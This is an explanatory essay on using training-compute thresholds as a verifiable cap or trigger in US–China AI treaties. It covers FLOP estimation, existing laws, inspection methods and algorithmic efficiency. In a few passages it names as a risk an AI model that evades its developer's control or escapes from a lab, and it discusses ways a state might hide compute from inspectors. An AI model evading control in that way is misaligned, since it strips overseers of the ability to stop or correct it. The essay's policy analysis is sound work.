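# Training-compute thresholds as a shared limit for AI treaties with different aims

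## What a training-compute threshold is, and three reasons states might agree on one

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to AI models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, or refrain from training it at all. The European Union and California have such thresholds in law. Researchers have also proposed treaties based on a threshold, with the United States and China as the essential parties, but no state has signed one.

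An AI treaty between rivals has to limit something that each side's inspectors can verify about the other, because the parties would not take each other's word. Ideally it would limit how dangerous a model is, but nobody can yet measure that. The scale of training at which models become especially dangerous is also unknown, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

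Testing finished models helps less than one might hope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests, and its *More compute, more capability* shows that a model's measured ability changes with the amount of computing testers let it use on a task. Two honest inspectors could therefore test the same model and get different results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The laboratories have not agreed on a measure either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic,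 Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model, which serves as a measurable proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Models that take more operations to train tend to predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute in regulation, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk and grants that capability tests would track risk more closely. It favors compute because compute is cheaper to measure and can be known earlier. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and an outside party can verify it, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test.

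### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes a large body of data. For a language model, the data is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment requires many arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

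For a language model of the usual design, a good estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. To make its prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations, or four more. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion) therefore needs about 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures are close to the ones for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The formula ignores some smaller terms. Many newer models also send each token through only part of the network,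 and for those the formula should count only the active parameters, meaning the ones used to process a given token.

An inspector who knows neither figure can calculate the same total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The model above would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19 weeks on 10,000 chips. Real training runs do not keep chips fully busy; at half the rated speed, the same job would take 38 weeks.

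Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, and is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can cover the same distance as a fast one, given more time. Similarly, a developer with half the chips can reach the same training compute in twice the time. A threshold in FLOP therefore doesn't limit how many chips anyone may own. A rule about chip ownership has to use FLOP/s, and the first American threshold, which Heim and Koessler discuss, came with a separate reporting rule in FLOP/s for large computing clusters.

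There is less agreement about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that regulators usually also count post-training, the later stages that turn the raw model into a useful one. The choice hardly mattered when pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total, but that share has since been falling. Heim and Koessler also thought the exact method of measurement mattered little, because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equalled about six months of growth. That seems reasonable if crossing the threshold only triggers a reporting requirement, but less so if a twofold error could determine whether a training run is legal.

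### Triggers, caps and the thresholds now in law

A trigger is a threshold above which a developer has a duty, such as notification or testing, but may still train. A cap is a threshold above which training is forbidden.

Setting the threshold too low does more harm with a cap than with a trigger. If a trigger is too low, some developers have to test harmless models, and the tests show that they are harmless. If a cap is too low, those models are never built, and no later step corrects the error. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A trigger at that line would add to the regulator's workload, while a cap would outlaw all of those models.

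Much of the academic support for compute thresholds is for using them as triggers. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter, followed by closer examination to decide what precautions a model needs, and they say that compute alone should generally not settle that question. A cap does settle it by compute alone, so anyone proposing one needs a further argument. Scher and colleagues argue that an overshoot could be irreversible, so their draft combines monitoring of medium-sized training runs with a cap at 10^24 FLOP, below the scale of many existing models. Other proposals also combine a trigger with a cap, some with exceptions, such as one for a multinational research consortium.

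The three best-known thresholds in law have all been triggers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first such threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. Developers training a model with more compute than that had to notify the US government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

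The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

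California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, returns to a threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers who cross the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large developers must also publish a safety framework, while those with revenue under $500 million must produce a lighter transparency report. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026, though Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a federal litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. Newsom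 has since proposed an emergency shutdown power and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Rubio-Licht (2026) describes the plan, which is not law, in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would fall under the European rule but neither American one. Unlike a treaty cap, none of the three instruments forbids training runs above a given size, and none is a promise by one state to another.

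### Three aims and what each one measures

California's single compute threshold already serves more than one purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out the catastrophic risks the law is meant to prevent, including a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. People who worry about one of these risks don't always worry about the other. States have a third concern, that a rival may develop powerful AI first, and a domestic law can do little about it.

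The misuse aim is to keep people from using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The risk depends on the capabilities available to any malicious actor, which may be well short of the best in the world. A terrorist group uses the models it can download, rent or steal, and an older model is still dangerous if it is capable enough for an attack. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk one day.

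The loss-of-control aim is to prevent AI systems that act against human intent and that nobody can stop or correct. The relevant quantity is the capability of the most advanced system anywhere. It makes no difference whether the developer has released that system, because a model that can escape control might do so from inside the laboratory. It also doesn't matter much which country built it. Scher and colleagues argue from this aim that a halt has to cover every state.

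The race aim is to reduce the pressure on rival states to develop AI faster than they judge safe for fear of falling behind. It concerns each rival's capability and speed relative to the other's, so a government might accept either a low or a high level of AI capability as long as its competitor is not about to pull ahead. Each side's beliefs matter nearly as much as the facts, because a state that suspects a secret project will behave much as if there were one. Of the three aims, this one therefore depends most on verification.

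The three quantities can change independently. Suppose the leading laboratories stop training larger models, but a copy of last year's best model leaks onto the internet. Criminals then have much better options, even though the most advanced system is no more capable than before. If two rivals instead both double their pace, the system that might escape control arrives sooner, but neither rival gains on the other.

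Parties with different concerns might agree to limit training compute because it feeds general capability, and so bears to some degree on all of those concerns. If the treaty limited a test score instead, the parties would have to agree on the threat before they could agree on the test. A party concerned with misuse would want to examine knowledge of pathogens, one concerned with loss of control would want to examine deception and the ability to work unsupervised, and one concerned with the race might care most about military applications or AI research itself. A compute limit lets each party keep its own reasons, and an inspector can count operations without holding any view on which danger is the real one.

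Advocates of a slowdown recognise that others may support one for different reasons. Scher and colleagues write that people may support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI, because it would also help against misuse and geopolitical instability. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" the most advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. They add that one might want this for many reasons, and that their own is existential risk. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists electricity use, lost jobs and inequality among the reasons the public might favour a slowdown.

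States that agree to measure training compute may still disagree on where to set the limit, because a threshold that suits one aim may be too high or too low for another. Their reasons for agreeing would also matter when someone asked to lift the limit. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs until researchers have had years of success in aligning AI systems and strong controls on misuse exist, and they allow that governments may want to add conditions on unemployment or geopolitical stability. A state that joined only to slow its rival might want to leave well before then, or might prefer never to lift the limit.

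## Why computing power is easier to count and withhold than data or ideas

Training an advanced AI model takes computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle restrict any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes what has become the standard case for restricting computing power, starting with how heavily developers depend on it. The computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, a 350-million-fold increase. The amount a dollar buys doubled only roughly every two years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on chips. They would probably not have spent that much if they could have got the same results with less computing power.

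Developers depend on data too, so dependence doesn't settle the matter. Sastry and colleagues add four properties that make compute practical to control. It is detectable, because a leading training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it from particular users. It is quantifiable. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies controlling several steps in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

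| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. When one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else's access. Data can at least be counted in tokens, but its quality also matters and has no agreed unit.

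Skilled people are harder to assess. Measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and certain fields, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about. The MIRI draft treaty still restricts AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting compute alone would let capability grow through better algorithms, and they think inspectors could police the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. The inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which are all much less conclusive than counting chips.

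The trained model is the hardest thing to find, because it is a file and one copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use models can't be enough for the most severe risks, and that governments also need rules on development, which requires large, visible resources.

Concentration of supply supports the other three properties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They argue that states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre and halt production if tracking failed.

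The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the case for compute but notes that excludability also makes it politically contested, because some countries already enforce export controls on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a Chinese negotiator may well see a treaty built on withholding chips as an extension of that policy.

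### Which advantages carry over from domestic law to a treaty

Heim and Koessler give a longer list, written with domestic regulators in mind. They say training compute tracks both risk and cost, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, can be known before a model is trained or released, and can be verified by outsiders. Most of these properties also matter to a treaty, though some matter more than others.

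Limiting compute makes sense only if compute is linked to risk, at least imperfectly. Ease of measurement is also useful in every setting, although rival states would need to agree on a method in much more detail than a company and its regulator do.

Being able to estimate compute in advance matters most under a cap, because if inspectors learn late that a model has crossed it, the forbidden model already exists. A regulator who learns late that a model has crossed a reporting threshold can still ask for the report.

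Heim and Koessler use "hard to circumvent" to mean that a developer using given methods can't cut compute without getting a weaker model. A developer could more easily make a model score badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to find. This difficulty helps a treaty against parties that try to comply only on paper, but it doesn't protect against a party that uses the compute and conceals it.

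Outside verification is the feature a treaty needs most, but the domestic version doesn't carry over to treaties. Heim and Koessler mainly have in mind cloud companies, which can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model. The cloud company and the developer both answer to the regulator under domestic law, but under a treaty they both answer to the government whose honesty is in question. Existing laws also haven't tested outside verification much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's rules, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A regulator can at least demand a company's records and fine it for a false number, which neither Washington nor Beijing could do to the other.

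The link between computing power and cost matters mainly for domestic regulation. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024 and a 10^26 run at $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork. Major powers negotiating a treaty have no special reason to spare them, and neither sum would deter a state. Cost does indicate how many other actors could afford to break the limit, and that number grows as computing gets cheaper.

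### From chips to operations

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre can work out how much training they could do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 report with that title, would have American cloud companies use this formula when they report customers' usage to the government:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. An NVIDIA H100, the chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP each second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. The table applies this rate to California's threshold (10^26 FLOP) and to the MIRI draft's training cap (10^24) and monitoring threshold (10^22). The power column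 assumes about one kilowatt per chip, the figure behind Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips.

| Training compute | Chips and time | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 chips for 90 days | 32 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 chips for 29 days | 1 megawatt | $31 million |
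| 10^22 FLOP | 16 chips for 18 days | 16 kilowatts | $500,000 |

Utilisation is the term an inspector can't find on a specification sheet. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest 30% for language models and 40% for others, but say they are unsure. At 30%, the largest run in the table would take 120 days.

The properties that make compute easy to count and withhold weaken further down the table. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find facilities of different sizes. Satellites reliably pick out those drawing more than 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, because they need cooling towers or large chiller plants that look unusual beside a building of that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that on a hospital or supermarket roof. At 100 chips, the installation fits in a 12-metre container, and its electricity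 use does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open study, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is therefore easier to enforce than one of 10^24, but a developer might still evade it. Ten thousand chips, close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect, would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

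Chips also become harder to withhold if a treaty has to lower its threshold over time because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less compute. Diverting a billion dollars' worth of chips would leave traces throughout the supply chain, but a small company could afford half a million dollars' worth, and a shipment that size could go missing in transit.

Scher and colleagues propose limiting unregistered hardware as well as training. Their draft requires monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the rate above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10^24 cap, so an unregistered cluster is too slow to be worth using for a forbidden run. It could still complete a 10^22 run in less than three weeks, so the duty to report runs between the two thresholds would depend partly on people's willingness to comply.

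### What inspectors would have to establish

An inspector who knows what a set of chips could do must still find out what it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into claims that an inspector would need to check. Each party first declares its large computing clusters and how it uses them. The inspector must then establish that the declared uses are accurate and within the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the party has no undeclared large clusters. For a compute threshold, checking the rules is the easy part, because an inspector who trusts the declared total only has to compare it with the limit.

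Baker and colleagues reason that a party wanting to cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if a state could keep a large one secret.

#### Checking declared work

To check that a declared training run took place as described, inspectors could rerun parts of it and compare the results. They would need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and acknowledge that this would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes that an inspector take a digital fingerprint of everything that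 enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produces matching traffic. The proposal explicitly leaves undeclared clusters to other methods.

#### Accounting for known data centres

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors add up the chip-hours available, subtract those that verified work explains, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. The answer depends heavily on the threshold. If inspectors can explain 95% of what a data centre with 100,000 chips did over 90 days, the other 5% could amount to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below a cap of 10^26 FLOP but sixteen times a cap of 10^24.

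Physical measurements can reduce the amount of computing that goes unaccounted for, but not yet by enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that they are more informative if inspectors can also rerun the declared work. A prototype in the forum post *FLOP around and find out* estimates training compute from outside signals with a median error of about 10%, but it is less accurate when the operator tries to deceive inspectors. Under a low cap, errors of that size could hide a whole forbidden run.

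#### Finding hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten consider searching for the buildings that house AI chips the check most likely to fail as thresholds fall. Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking the chips themselves, which come from few factories and remain traceable even if their owner spreads them across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, together they could complete about thirty training runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days.

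Many of the million untraced chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has bothered to trace, and governments can demand records that researchers can't. But the figure shows how thorough the first inventory would have to be. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a treaty tracked all new chips reliably, the parties would have to search for old ones only once, on joining. They don't think inspectors could rule out with full confidence that a determined state had hidden a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a cluster at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

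A developer might also divide a run among many small sites, none large enough to need registering. MIRI, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, examined this possibility in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft already prohibited such runs, but its definition of a registrable cluster had made them hard to detect. The drafters responded by adding a limit on the total memory of the chips in a cluster, which makes evasion costlier and requires more sites. They also rely on the initial inventory of chips, whistleblower protection, and short-notice inspections, and conclude that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. Their argument is strongest for very large runs, because these would involve many people. It also depends on a complete inventory, since a state that had hidden a large stock of chips would begin with a considerable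 advantage.

#### What exists and what needs research

Ansari rated twenty hardware-based methods by readiness. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records good enough for monitoring, and power meters can roughly indicate activity. Software can recognise AI training with about 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work. The least mature methods are the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations. NVIDIA designed the existing counters in its H100 chip for finding faults, and they would offer weak protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, followed by about four more years before enough chips have them.

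Experts disagree about whether such hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports opinions ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Some methods need no new technology. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and the others are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A state could start using the first three soon, but they work less well when a violation involves few people or those people are loyal. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

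That would establish how many chips there are and where, but it wouldn't prove what they are computing if the operator wanted to deceive the inspectors. The MIRI draft's remedy is to switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify and check that it stays off. This is technically sound but expensive, because most AI chips spend their time running existing models for paying customers.

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually build all six layers, but they analyze only work that occupies thousands of leading chips for several months. At the rates used here, 3,200 chips running for 90 days perform 10^25 FLOP. A 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips for a month is smaller than the work they analyze, so their optimism doesn't extend to the MIRI draft's cap.

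### Agreeing on what to count

Even two honest parties could report different totals for the same training run. Georgetown University's CSET, a think tank, notes that the industry has no common standard for compute accounting, and that some large companies don't measure it consistently across divisions. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that thresholds can't achieve their aim without clear standards, and recommends some. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper, found no other openly available guidelines, and points out that the Forum's represent the industry's interests. It recommends that developers count all the compute a project uses.

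Some of the disagreements are basic. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Chips often carry out both in one step, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring tools count that step as one operation, which halves the count.

Number formats cause a similar problem. A chip can represent each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Kimpson and colleagues list the peak speeds of an NVIDIA A100: 19.5 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is for whole-number arithmetic, so it doesn't count floating-point operations. Biden's order covered both kinds of operation, while the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point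 ones. Most training still uses floating-point arithmetic, but a treaty with the EU's wording would give developers a reason to switch to whole numbers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If equivalence depends on the number of bits, as it does in the draft's formula for chip performance, an 8-bit operation is equivalent to half a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit operation to two. Because the higher figure applies, an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so nobody can halve a total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors who work from chip-hours have to assume the operator used the fastest format unless it can prove otherwise. On an A100, this assumption doubles the estimate for a 16-bit run.

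The parties would also have to decide which stages of training count. The EU AI Act's explanatory text counts all compute intended to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only the initial stage. First, the research linking compute to performance is about that stage. Second, fine-tuning typically added only about 1% more compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Third, companies fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024 as the later stages have grown, and in a treaty, ignoring those stages would leave an obvious way round the cap.

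The MIRI draft, by contrast, defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, from the first stage to reinforcement learning, and sets a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model. The lower cap would apply to every model that existed before the treaty. Some relevant compute would still be hard to assign. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets more capability per operation than ordinary training would give. The treaty would have to specify whether the larger model's training compute counts again towards the total for every smaller model that learns from it.

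## How better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability

Even if the parties settled all these accounting questions and trusted each other's totals, a threshold fixed in FLOP would constrain capability less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train when a treaty is signed might take 10^25 a few years later, so a cap between those figures would prohibit it at first and later allow it. How fast this happens and how much it matters depend on why compute is linked to capability.

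### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Heim and Koessler justify using compute as a proxy for risk on the grounds that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. The link between compute and loss is much firmer than the other two.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Their trends spanned six orders of magnitude, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recounts. In the form now usual, this scaling law is

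L = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, since text is never perfectly predictable, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

The constants vary with the data and with how developers divide text into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts α at 0.093 for small models of the current design, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. The paper cites an influential 2022 study that found an α of 0.154, which would mean a reduction of about 30%. The shape of the curve is well established, but it describes a single training method. A better method lowers a or raises α, so the same compute gives a lower loss.

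Pretraining loss is a rough guide to capability. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

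In 2026 the mismatch reversed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early that year than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), capability measures did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, which was on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the acceleration.

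Even where loss and general capability are correlated, loss doesn't predict which specific abilities a model will have. A developer can forecast its next model's loss quite well and still not know whether that model will be able to design a virus.

The link from capability to risk is the weakest, because much of the risk depends on factors other than the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number of malicious actors, what they are able and willing to do, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Some models pose little danger despite their high training compute, and others may be very dangerous even though they took little compute to train.

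### Hooker's objection and the reply

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Heim and Koessler agree that she identifies real challenges, but they think she misdescribes the laws that use thresholds and overlooks that a crude threshold can be good enough if it serves only as a first filter.

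Heim and Koessler also distinguish falling compute requirements from evasion. Better methods let everyone use less compute, but they regard this as gradual progress in the field that regulators can respond to by updating the threshold.

That is a fair defence of a domestic trigger, but it works less well for a treaty cap. If a state can train a forbidden kind of model within the limit, the cap has stopped working, whether or not anyone meant to get round it. Lowering the cap then requires the agreement of a rival that may be benefiting. The defence also assumes that the change is slow, which is an empirical question.

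### Effective compute

Researchers describe the change with a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = C × g^t

C is the number of operations performed, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the number of years since the reference date. If g is 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now will be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP at today's efficiency. It follows that a capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t operations after t years.

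The idea of effective compute goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used it to combine the growth in compute with the growth in efficiency on one graph. The idea has since become common in the industry. In 2024, Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not passed the fourfold rise in effective compute that its safety policy used as a threshold.

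Effective compute leaves out a lot as a description of progress. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of the economics of automation, lists several of the concept's simplifications but still treats it as useful enough to keep. One is that a single multiplier can't show whether an improvement works equally well for small and large training runs. Another is that the formula treats reducing the compute needed for old capabilities and making new ones possible as the same kind of progress, although the first may be happening faster. If so, training runs below a threshold could reach last year's capabilities sooner than the formula suggests, while the most advanced models still needed very large runs.

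Treaty inspectors would also find g harder to measure than C. They can work out C from the chips used and the running time, but g isn't a property of any machine, so they would have to infer it by comparing models.

### Estimating the yearly gain

The simplest way to estimate g is to fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues report that Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

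Estimates of how fast training efficiency has improved can be very different depending on which language models are compared. On Epoch AI's index, PaLM, a Google model from April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, scores 115. Two far smaller models from April 2024, Microsoft's phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama 3-8B, both score about 117. Training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3-8B and 7.5 × 10^22 for phi-3-mini, based on published token counts and six operations per parameter per token. Comparing PaLM with phi-3-mini implies that efficiency rose more than fivefold a year, while comparing it with Llama 3-8B implies less than twofold.

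Both figures are somewhat misleading. Phi-3-mini was trained partly on text written by other models, and the formula doesn't count the compute those models used. Meta trained Llama 3-8B on far more text than is efficient for its size, to get a small model that is cheap to run. The index scores also have wide error margins.

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of historical language models and found that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months. That is a 2.83-fold gain each year, close to the usual figure of threefold. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. However, developers adopted better algorithms while also building larger models, and the method cannot easily separate the two effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique arguing that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of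 ten.

A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher estimate. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so models from different periods rarely take the same tests. To compare them, the paper uses the overlaps between tests to put all the models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as two chess players who never met can be compared through the opponents they had in common.

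The sixfold and threefold figures measure somewhat different things. The 2024 analysis measured how well models predict text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after pretraining. What finished models can do is what matters for a treaty, so the benchmark-based figure is more relevant, though it also depends more on the choice of tests.

The table shows how different rates of algorithmic progress would change the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The lowest rate is an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for 2012 to 2023.

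| Yearly gain | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

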